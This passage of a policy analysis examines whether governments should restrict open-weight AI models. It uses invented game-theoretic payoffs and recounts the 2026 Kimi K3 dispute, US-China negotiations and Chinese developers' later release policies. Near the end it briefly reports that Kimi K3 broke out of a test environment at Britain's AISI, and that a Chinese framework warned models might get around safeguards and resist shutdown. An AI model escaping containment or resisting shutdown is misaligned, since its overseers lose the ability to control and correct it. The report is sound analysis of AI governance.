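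| Channel | Share of harm | Fraction stopped | Fraction not displaced | Contribution to *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American clouds running the model | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.180 |
| Chips rented from American companies | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| New downloads from American sites to private machines | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Existing private copies and foreign hosts | 0.25 | 0 | – | 0 |

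The total is about 0.23. Someone who just added up the channels within American reach would get 0.75 and recommend restriction, since that is above the 0.55 threshold in the release game. Imperfect compliance lowers the estimate to 0.54, and displacement lowers it further to about 0.23.

Police and security companies' reports on attacks are the best source for the first column, if they record which model the attackers used and where it ran. Past responses, like Hugging Face's in October, can help fill in the second. The third is the hardest to fill in, because it depends on which foreign hosts stay open and how good the substitutes are. The piracy studies suggest that blocking one site and blocking many should be separate cases, but their percentages shouldn't go into the table, since they measure film fans' behaviour. A range for each number would show the uncertainty better than a single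 guess.

The number of files removed is a poor measure of a restriction's effect. If 50 sites hold the same model and 49 delete it, the number of copies falls by 98%, but use may hardly change because everyone can go to the last site. Removing a single file can also matter a lot if most attackers depend on it. Traffic to the closed site can be misleading too. Traffic to The Pirate Bay fell by at least 80% while its users were moving to other torrent sites.

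A better measure is total use of the model and its close substitutes across all hosts, before and after the restriction. Use may have been rising or falling anyway, so the analyst also needs a comparison, such as countries where few people relied on the closed host. Private use won't appear in any host's records, so if downloads fall but attacks using the model continue at the same rate, the restriction has probably made harmful use harder to see without reducing it.

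## Add the other governments

In the last example, the controllable share, *s*, fell by more than half because attackers moved to hosts that an American restriction couldn't reach. If foreign governments closed those hosts, *s* might pass the 0.55 threshold at which restriction becomes worthwhile, but it would stay low if they protected them. The US government's best choice therefore depends partly on what it expects China and other governments to do, and their best choices depend on what the United States does.

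Suppose a published model threatens each of two governments with 100 units of harm. Equal harm is a reasonable starting point because people can misuse a model anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. Each government can adapt, which costs 15 and averts 40 of its own harm, or restrict, which costs 30. These numbers are again invented.

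### When each can leave the work to the other

In the spillover game, each restriction prevents 30 units of harm in both countries, perhaps because it closes hosts that attackers everywhere use. The table shows one government's payoffs.

| | The other restricts | The other adapts |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | −70 | −100 |
| It adapts | −45 | −75 |

Adapting leaves each government 25 better off, whatever the other does. Both therefore adapt and get −75, although they would each get −70 if both restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does best by adapting while the other restricts.

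A promise to restrict achieves nothing by itself here, because either government would gain 25 by breaking it. A penalty above 25 could make the promise hold if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 50.

No court can reliably impose such a penalty on a large country, but the two governments will face each other again when the next model comes out. A government that cheats gains 25 once. If the other government then never restricts again, the one that cheated gets −75 instead of −70 on every later model, a loss of 5 each time. Cheating is therefore a mistake only if a government gives the next model at least 83% as much weight as this one. If the other side needs two models to discover the cheating, the figure rises to 91%. Inspections help because they reveal cheating sooner.

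### When restriction needs both

In the displacement game, attackers move to whichever country still has hosts, so a restriction by one government alone averts no harm. Restrictions by two governments together avert 60 units of harm for each.

| | The other restricts | The other adapts |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | −70 | −130 |
| It adapts | −75 | −75 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both governments restrict and one where both adapt. Restricting together is better than adapting by 5, but restricting alone is worse by 55. If a government thinks the other will restrict with probability *p*, restricting has an expected payoff of −130 + 60*p*. This beats the −75 from adapting only when *p* is above 55/60, or about 92%. Two governments that would both like to restrict may therefore never do so, because neither is confident enough that the other will.

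Promises matter more in this game because a government that expects the other to keep its word wants to keep its own. Neither government has much reason to lie, since one that adapts gets −75 whatever the other does. The exception is a rival that wants the other to lose 30 for nothing. Inspections can make a government more confident that the other is restricting. Suppose it starts out 80% sure, and a government that is restricting always passes the inspection, while one that is only pretending passes a quarter of the time. After a pass, it should be 94% sure.

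Fast inspections also reduce the loss from restricting alone. If a government can find out within days that it is alone, and lift its restriction after losing only 5, its payoff is −80 instead of −130. It then needs to be only 50% confident that it won't be alone to justify restricting.

It could also work for one government to restrict first. By backward induction, it can start safely because the second government, seeing a firm restriction, gets −70 if it joins in and −75 if it doesn't. This fails in the spillover game, where the second government would adapt anyway. It also fails in the displacement game if the second government secretly gains more than 5 from the model's spread, through sales or influence abroad. The first government shouldn't start if it thinks the chance of such a gain is above about 8%, and the chance is surely higher when the second government is the developer's own.

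A side payment can sometimes make joint restriction worthwhile for both governments. Joint restriction is worth 5 to each government, but the developer's government might lose 8 in sales. If the other government offered it a tariff concession worth 4, both would still come out 1 ahead. If the loss were more than 10, their combined benefit, no side payment could leave both better off.

Attackers may have more than two countries to choose from. If a restriction needs five other governments to join, and they decide independently, a government has to be about 98% sure that each will join. China has been offering AI cooperation to the countries an American-led restriction would need. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should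 learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

### What incident reports can do

Shared incident reports mainly help governments adapt, because a warning about an attack in one country lets the other patch sooner. If the reports raised the harm averted by adapting from 40 to 50, adapting would give −65. Both governments would then prefer adapting together to restricting together in either game, so they would no longer have a reason for a joint ban.

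Reports can also show that a model is more harmful than anyone thought. Suppose the harm is 200, and each measure averts the same share of it as before. In the displacement game, the confidence a government needs falls from 92% to 79%. In the spillover game, the temptation to leave the work to the other government rises from 25 to 35, but the loss when both do so rises from 5 to 25. Joint restriction is then easier to sustain over several models, though harder to achieve for a single model.

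The agreements between Washington and Beijing mostly help with adaptation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that after a summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors, and China confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue. In September the two presidents agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two sides are to use it to alert each other to serious incidents, and Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. But President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

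None of the reported agreements requires either government to restrict a published model or admit inspectors. In mid-November, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps matter because a government may prefer to hide an incident that embarrasses one of its own developers.

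### Kimi K3, from announcement to retreat

The US government had considered restricting Chinese models well before Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

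Within days of Kimi K3's announcement on 16 July, officials were again discussing a ban. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. The same day Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

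ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that a Moonshot executive had already denied distilling other companies' models, and that the Chinese embassy called Kratsios' comments "entirely unfounded". Several AI researchers also doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distill Fable. Because of the June ban, Fable had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 appeared. Kratsios' post gave no evidence that would settle the matter.

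Officials had several tools to choose from, and they would have affected different people.

| Option | Main effect | Who would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Americans could not do business with the company | People who already had copies |
| Entity List | Suppliers would need a licence to sell Moonshot American chips and other controlled goods | Anyone running the published weights |
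| Host liability | American hosts would have to guarantee the model's security and pay for breaches | Foreign hosts and private machines |
| Limits on cloud companies | American clouds could not deal with Chinese makers of open models | Foreign hosts and private machines |

ComplexDiscovery notes that the Entity List mainly controls exports to the listed company, although Axios describes it as effectively cutting off American access. Sanctions might have affected American hosts more than they first appear to, because Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, those hosts would probably have had to stop offering the model.

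Opponents organised quickly. On 22 July nearly 200 startups asked Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few large American suppliers. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry letter against "premature restrictions on open models". The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and IBM. The letter had 77 signatories by 28 July, so @IT probably gives too early a date when it reports 235 companies by the end of that week. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports more than 230 signatories in September, while The Decoder reports a similar number of members in a separate security alliance that Nvidia launched.

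Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company also released tools for running the model more efficiently. By early August the administration had backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Its new framework for testing advanced models was voluntary and explicitly did not cover open models once developers had released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

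A threat can deter a release only if withholding the model avoids the punishment. Bessent had threatened to punish distillation, not publication, and Moonshot had already trained Kimi K3, so keeping the weights private wouldn't have protected it. Its decision to release them therefore doesn't show that it thought Washington was bluffing.

The reason for the retreat is also uncertain. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times, attributes it to the outcry from Silicon Valley. But the administration had shelved the June blacklist before that campaign began, and industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi's visit in September. Trade diplomacy alone may explain the retreat, or pressure from Beijing may have added to pressure from companies at home.

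### Who had a point

Security officials could cite the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 that UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published on 23 July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten tries. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

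Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and unlike the American models, it was about to become downloadable. These results don't show that Kimi K3 is the most dangerous model, and the simulated network had no active defenders. But an official could reasonably worry more about a weaker model that nobody can withdraw than about a stronger one that its developer can shut off.

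Critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using such worries to get rid of cheaper rivals. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", and a source told Axios that every three to five months the laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

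Amodei's proposals would still hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they don't prove that its motives are pure. But the test requirement would also apply to Anthropic, unlike a ban on Chinese models. The other side, including Nvidia and Meta, also had money at stake. An analyst should use these interests to predict who will lobby for what, and judge the safety claims by the evidence.

Companies use Chinese models mostly for price and control. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (roughly, per word fragment), though that comparison leaves out the cost of running a model on one's own machines. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility", and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A restriction would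 impose losses on such companies even if none of them would misuse a model.

Chinese critics made a similar case. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the analyst Ma Jihua, who saw the American plans as a sign of anxiety about losing a monopoly, and the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who thought a ban would be hard to enforce and would distort the American market. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and quotes nobody who favours a restriction. But Sharma, an American law professor who worries about dependence on China, also thinks a ban would be hard to enforce, since nobody can embargo weights the way they can equipment. Sharma adds that an outright ban on downloads may not be lawful.

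### Capability or competition?

Officials who fear what attackers could do with a model and officials who fear Chinese competition may both call for restriction, but they will probably behave differently afterwards.

| | Fear of dangerous capability | Fear of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models they target | Any that do badly on a safety test, including American ones | Chinese ones, including harmless ones |
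| When they act | After a test or an attack | When Chinese models gain customers |
| What they want from Beijing | Joint restriction and warnings | Little, since they want its companies to lose |
| What would satisfy them | Patches, or proof that the risk is small | A good, cheap American substitute |

Competition adds a payoff for restricting. In the spillover game, Washington restricts regardless of what Beijing does if hurting a Chinese rival is worth more than 25 to it. In the displacement game, the threshold is 55, and above it Washington restricts even if Beijing doesn't, although restricting alone averts no harm. If Beijing would retaliate with trade measures that lower Washington's payoff by 20, the thresholds rise to 45 and 75.

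Dependence is a further worry, for reasons of both competition and security. Sharma compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which rural American networks installed and Congress later paid to remove. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work still isn't finished. On this view, a government should act early, whether or not today's model is dangerous, because removal gets more expensive as more companies build on the same supplier's models.

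The comparison is weaker for a single model, since a company can keep its copy forever and may be able to switch to another model within months. Sharma accepts this and argues that dependence comes from needing the supplier's next release. Dependence of that kind would justify helping companies switch, but it gives little reason to delete a model they already have.

The House committees on China and homeland security published a report on 20 November that is mostly about dependence. Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The investigation began in April, so Kimi K3 can't have prompted it. Uren found the report's account of the security risks vague, partly because it warned of dangers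 that ordinary tests might not detect, which could be true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees examined, already treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files before it uses them.

Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees also want a national initiative to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. This makes sense as a response to dependence on Chinese models or competition from them. It would not reduce the danger from capable models and might increase it, because attackers could download a powerful American model just as easily as a Chinese one.

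Political pressure may change what companies do even without a law. Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also develops its own models, so Cursor may have had a commercial reason to switch. If other companies follow, Chinese developers will lose American customers, but attackers will still be able to use the copies they have.

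Since the summer, Washington has mostly acted on government purchasing and chips. An order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. In November, a Commerce Department rule tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which could delay the next flagship models from Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Beijing threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports, but Washington went ahead. So the fear of friction that seems to have protected Chinese firms in June doesn't always stop Washington from acting against them.

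These moves seem driven more by competition than by fear of attackers, but the chip rule is consistent with both motives. Officials who feared a published model and knew they couldn't recall it might sensibly try to slow its successor. Bessent combined the two concerns on 20 November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

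The best evidence of why officials want to restrict a Chinese open-weight model would be how they treat an American one that is equally good at cyberattacks. If they ignored the American model, fear of attackers would be a poor explanation for restricting the Chinese one. Amazon's Ergo or a successor may eventually provide such a case, if it catches up with the Chinese models on cyber tests.

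## Predict what developers will release next

A government has more influence over a developer's next model than over one already published, because the developer holds the only copies until it releases the weights.

Developers release new models often, so there are frequent chances to influence the next release with a threat. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days later, on 23 October. But a threat made just before publication is too late to change what the model learned in training.

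### Five choices

| Choice | What the developer gives up | What attackers can still do | When it must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as before | Nothing at first, but it risks a restriction | Use the full model | On release day |
| Remove dangerous material from training | Some skill, including skill that defenders want | Train the skill back in, at some expense | Months before release |
| Delay | Sales, and perhaps its lead over rivals | Use older models | Any time before release |
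| Offer hosted access only | Outsiders' improvements, and customers who need private copies | Get around safeguards or steal the weights | Any time before publication |
| Move abroad | Staff, home customers and official support | It depends on the new government | Long before release |

Anthropic recently delayed the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027 to finish its safeguards, according to the business reporter 刘晓洁 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Moving abroad is the hardest choice, partly because a government that controls AI exports can stop a developer from taking its technology along.

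An analyst can predict the choice by extending the earlier example, in which the developer got 50 from a release that the government tolerated and 10 from one that it restricted. Suppose offering only hosted access is worth 30 whatever the government does. Releasing a trimmed model, without the dangerous skills, is worth 42 if the government tolerates it and 10 if it doesn't, and the government is half as likely to restrict it as the full model. If the government restricts the full model with probability *p*, releasing that model is worth 50 − 40*p* and releasing the trimmed one is worth 42 − 16*p*. The developer releases the full model when *p* is below one third, releases the trimmed model when *p* is between one third and three quarters, and offers only hosted access when *p* is above three quarters.

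Trimming benefits the developer here only because it makes a restriction less likely. If officials would ban the model anyway, for instance because it is Chinese, the developer never trims. It releases the full model until *p* reaches 0.5 and then switches to hosting. Developers therefore have less reason to make open models safer when the threat of restriction comes from fear of competition than when it is tied to a particular danger.

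### Restraint that heads off a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled such restraint by polluters as a negotiation between a regulator and a company when a law is possible but not certain.

Suppose a law with a 50% chance of passing would make a developer remove 80% of its next model's dangerous ability, at a cost of 40. The developer expects to lose 20, so it will accept any voluntary deal that costs less than that. The government expects the law to remove 40% of the dangerous ability, so it will accept any deal that removes more. If removing 65% voluntarily would cost the developer 20, the deal will remove between 40% and 65%, depending on who bargains better. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, the government would accept a deal that removed just over 8%.

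The developer in this example always removes less than the law would have required, but the deal can still be good for the public because the law might not have passed. An analyst will undervalue voluntary restraint by comparing it with a perfect law and overvalue it by comparing it with no law at all.

In John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the threat of a law comes from citizens, who have to spend time and money to get it passed. Suppose each percentage point of danger removed is worth 0.5 to them, and a campaign certain to win the law requiring 80% removal costs them 15. If the developer voluntarily removes 50%, the campaign would gain them only another 15, exactly what it costs, so they don't campaign. They end up with 25, the same as if they had paid for the campaign and won the law. If the campaign cost 35, removing 10% would be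 enough to prevent it.

Maxwell and his co-authors also found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which fits the theory. Unlike the people living near a factory, many of the people a published model could harm live in other countries and can't campaign for a law in the developer's country. The developer can therefore ignore them and still prevent the law.

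If a developer is doing just enough to prevent a law, its restraint should weaken when a law becomes less likely. An analyst can test this by checking whether the developer kept its promises after a bill failed or a minister lost interest.

### How a weak safety floor backfires

A law can also make developers less careful if it applies to the wrong company. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety standard for the specialists who adapt an AI system lets its original developer do less to make it safe.

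In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it first, then a specialist adapts the model and can raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and in this example the two companies split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 0.5 costs four times as much as adding 0.25.

Backward induction starts with the specialist, who adds 0.25 because adding more would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns about 0.19.

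Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49, but only from the specialist. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist has to add all 0.49, which costs 0.240 and brings in 0.245. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. The developer earns 0.245 without investing in safety, which is more than 0.19, so it stops investing. The final product has a safety level of 0.49, slightly lower than with no regulation.

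With the same numbers, lowering the floor to 0.38 reduces safety further, to 0.38. But once the floor falls below 0.375, half of the revenue is worth so little that the developer starts contributing again. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some floor below the unregulated level backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

Safety floors on both companies work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. Safety doubles and both companies make more money. They wouldn't do this without regulation, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer had put in 0.5, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with about 0.13. The floor on the final product prevents this, so the developer can go first without that risk. A floor of 1 on the specialist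 alone would also double safety, but the developer would leave the specialist so much of the work that it would earn nothing.

This argument applies best to businesses that build products on someone else's model. It applies less well to open weights, because it assumes that specialists can only add safety, and anyone who downloads weights can remove it. An anonymous uploader also pays no fine. The argument is still a reason to worry about rules that make only hosts liable, because developers might then leave safety to the hosts, who can filter requests but can't change what is in a file that people download. Requiring developers to test their models with the safeguards removed would address that.

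### What counts as open

Many laws treat open models differently from closed ones, so the definition of "open" affects what developers publish. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but not if the developer makes money from them.

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a developer that picks a level of openness between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). The regulator sets an openness threshold and penalizes a developer that falls below it. The developer becomes more open only if the penalty exceeds the threshold multiplied by its cost of full openness.

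With one plausible set of numbers in the formula, full openness costs the developer 1.34. If publishing the weights is enough to count as open, say at 0.5 on the openness scale, any penalty above 0.67 persuades the developer to publish them. If the law also requires the training data and code, the threshold rises to 1 and the penalty has to exceed 1.34. Tightening the definition while leaving the penalty at 1 would therefore turn an open developer into a closed one. The cost of openness also rises with the model's performance, so the same law tends to open only weaker models.

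Qiu and colleagues treat openness as generally good but acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety. A generous exemption for open models gives the developer of a dangerous model a reason to publish it when it might otherwise have kept the model on its own servers. If a rule instead restricts open models, a developer can avoid it by staying just outside the definition, for example by sending the weights to a thousand customers under contract.

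### Chinese developers in autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls include a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. Models that officials judge "world-leading" could face limits on deployment overseas. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

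Over the next seven weeks, four large Chinese developers released more cautious models or policies. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Alibaba launched its new flagship Qwen model in mid-November without publishing the weights.

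DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek puts a new model on one of three levels, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
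| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin |

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, since those filters don't come with the weights. At L2 it also considers releasing the model in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

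The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, legal, product and other teams. Outside experts join only when DeepSeek invites them. 刘晓洁 doubts that companies will always enforce such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

The strictest level may rarely matter. In April, DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the best closed models, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). A developer that far behind gives up little by promising not to publish frontier models, unless it reaches the frontier in one dangerous area before the others. The L2 rules are a better test because the leading open-weight developer will face them often.

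### Did the ministry's draft cause this?

Ding and Anderson present the weaker cyber abilities as a response to the ministry's draft, but the dates support this for only some of the changes.

| Change | Date | Could the draft have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu warns organisations about flaws before publishing GLM-5.3 | August | No |
| Moonshot removes attack material from training | Released 23 October | Almost certainly not |
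| Tencent reduces Hy4's cyber functions | Early November | Perhaps, if it made the change late |
| Alibaba keeps its flagship's weights private | Mid-November | Yes |
| DeepSeek publishes its policy | 3 December | Yes |

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro one week after the draft, which is too little time to choose new training material, train a model of that size and test it in response. Officials may have warned Moonshot in advance, but an analyst would need evidence of the warning before relying on it. The draft could still have affected when Moonshot published the weights, but there is little sign that it did, since Moonshot waited 12 days after the launch, compared with 11 for Kimi K3.

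Earlier events are more likely to have changed the training. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China (2026). In September, a Chinese standards committee warned in a new safety framework that the most powerful models might get around safeguards and resist being shut down. Moonshot also had more direct reasons. British and American testers had found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and the US government was threatening sanctions. Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at Britain's AISI, though it didn't go on to attack other companies.

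DeepSeek's change is harder to explain. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which would give any developer a reason to look careful. But DeepSeek was already testing its models for extreme risks in 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025). Its willingness to keep a model private seems new. As recently as July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would openly release even its strongest models. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) takes the remark from Russian retellings, so the exact words are uncertain.

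Developers also have commercial reasons to keep weights private. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, other cloud companies could sell access to it without DeepSeek's involvement. Inc. Russia points out that keeping the strongest models private would make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's own service, though they could still switch to rivals' open models. By April, six months before the draft, ChinaTalk had reported that Chinese laboratories were moving away from open source.

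*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) explains why this might happen as a developer catches up. In the paper's model, each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best competitor as possible, or as little behind as possible. Publishing an AI model brings the developer help from outsiders but also helps its competitors.

Suppose a developer is at 80, the leader is at 100 and a third company is at 78. Publishing would move the developer up by 6, the leader by 2 and the third company by 10. The developer publishes because it gains 4 on the leader, and the third company is still too far behind to matter. Suppose instead that the developer leads at 100 and its nearest rival is at 95. Publishing would still move the developer up by 6, but it would move the rival up by 10, so the developer keeps the model private. Mladenovic and colleagues leave out safety, so their result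 shows that a developer near the frontier could keep its models private even if it had no concern about misuse and faced no threat from a government.

Commercial reasons explain keeping weights private much better than they explain weakening a model's hacking skills. A company that wants to sell hosted access has little reason to weaken a skill unless its customers or a government object to it. Moonshot's and Tencent's changes are therefore stronger evidence of concern about safety or regulation than Alibaba's decision is. But American companies had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months without any Chinese rule, so the commerce ministry may not have caused that concern.

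The draft may have hurried DeepSeek's policy, and it gives Alibaba one more reason to offer only hosted access, which the proposed controls don't cover. Comparing versions of the same model would provide better evidence of the draft's influence than the dates alone, because export controls apply only to what leaves China. If a developer kept the full hacking capabilities in a version for Chinese customers but removed them from the version it published worldwide, the export rule would be a likely cause.

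### Publishing before the deadline

An exemption for technology that is already public can encourage the releases that a government wants to prevent. Suppose publishing its next model now would be worth 40 to a developer. Publishing after it finished its safety work would be worth 55, but by then it would need a licence. Without the licence it could offer only hosted access, worth 20. If the developer thinks its chance of getting a licence is *q*, waiting is worth 20 + 35*q*. It therefore publishes before finishing the safety work whenever *q* is below about 57%, and the public gets a less carefully tested model.

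The government could avoid this by applying the new rule to everything published after the day it announced the draft, as tax authorities sometimes do to stop people from rushing through transactions. It could also make licences easier to get, which raises *q*. China's promise of simpler licensing for open-source exports should therefore help, although it also weakens the control. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration at least lets officials know what is coming, which matters because ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questioned in July whether Beijing had any way to catch a dangerous model before its developer published it.

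Signs that developers are rushing to release models before the rule takes effect would include shorter gaps between launch and publication, thinner safety reports and an unusual number of releases just before that date. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-day wait doesn't fit that pattern.

### When a rival publishes first

Holding back a model prevents less harm once a rival has published a similar one. Suppose a developer would lose 15 by holding back a model, and that doing so would prevent harm of 100, a fifth of which would fall on the developer through lawsuits, new rules or a damaged reputation. The developer holds the model back, because its share of the harm is 20, which is more than 15. If a rival publishes a comparable model, holding back might prevent harm of only 10. The developer's share falls to 2, so it publishes too.

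DeepSeek's policy has this effect built in, because a model's level depends on how it compares with what others have released. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 70 on a cyber test and the best open-weight model scores 65. The DeepSeek model is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is as dangerous as before. A new closed model can also move a DeepSeek model from L3 to L2 by raising the frontier.

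There's a reasonable case for judging a new model against those already available, since attackers gain little from a model weaker than one they can already download. But comparing overall scores can miss what a new model adds. If a rival's model needs dozens of chips and DeepSeek's runs on one, publishing DeepSeek's gives hacking skills to many people who couldn't run the rival's. And if several developers follow the same relative rule, each can release something slightly better than the last, adding a small risk each time while the total keeps growing. A fixed limit on what a model can do in each risk area would prevent this, but a developer that adopted one alone could lose customers to rivals that hadn't.

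A developer's restraint also has to be visible to influence its rivals. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that this strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners too. DeepSeek may well have tested the model, but competitors saw no results that could reassure them. Under its new policy, DeepSeek will record the safety margin for its most capable models in internal documents, so competitors won't see that either.

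## Judge whether the exchange will escalate or settle

A developer that plans another release will look at how the government treated the last one, so a restriction that isn't worthwhile for a single model may be worthwhile if it discourages the next release. But it may also discourage nobody and start a series of responses that leaves both sides worse off.

### A second release

In the release game with *s* at 0.2, the government gets −110 from restricting and −75 from adapting, so restricting leaves it 35 worse off. Suppose the developer will later have a second model with the same payoffs, and the government would respond to its release by adapting. Preventing that release would then spare the government a loss of 75.

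Suppose restricting the first model lowers the chance of a second release by *q*, and the government gives the second model *d* times the weight it gives the first. Restriction is worthwhile if 75*qd* is more than 35, so *qd* must exceed about 0.47. If *d* is 0.9, restriction must lower the chance of a second release by at least 52 percentage points. If *d* is 0.4, perhaps because the officials will soon leave office, restriction is never worthwhile, since even lowering that chance by 100 percentage points would be worth only 30.

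A drop of 52 points is hard to achieve, because the developer withholds a model only if it thinks restriction is at least 75% likely. If the first restriction raises its estimate from 20% to 60%, it still releases the second model and *q* is zero. An analyst should therefore judge whether the developer's estimate is likely to reach 75%, rather than how much it will rise.

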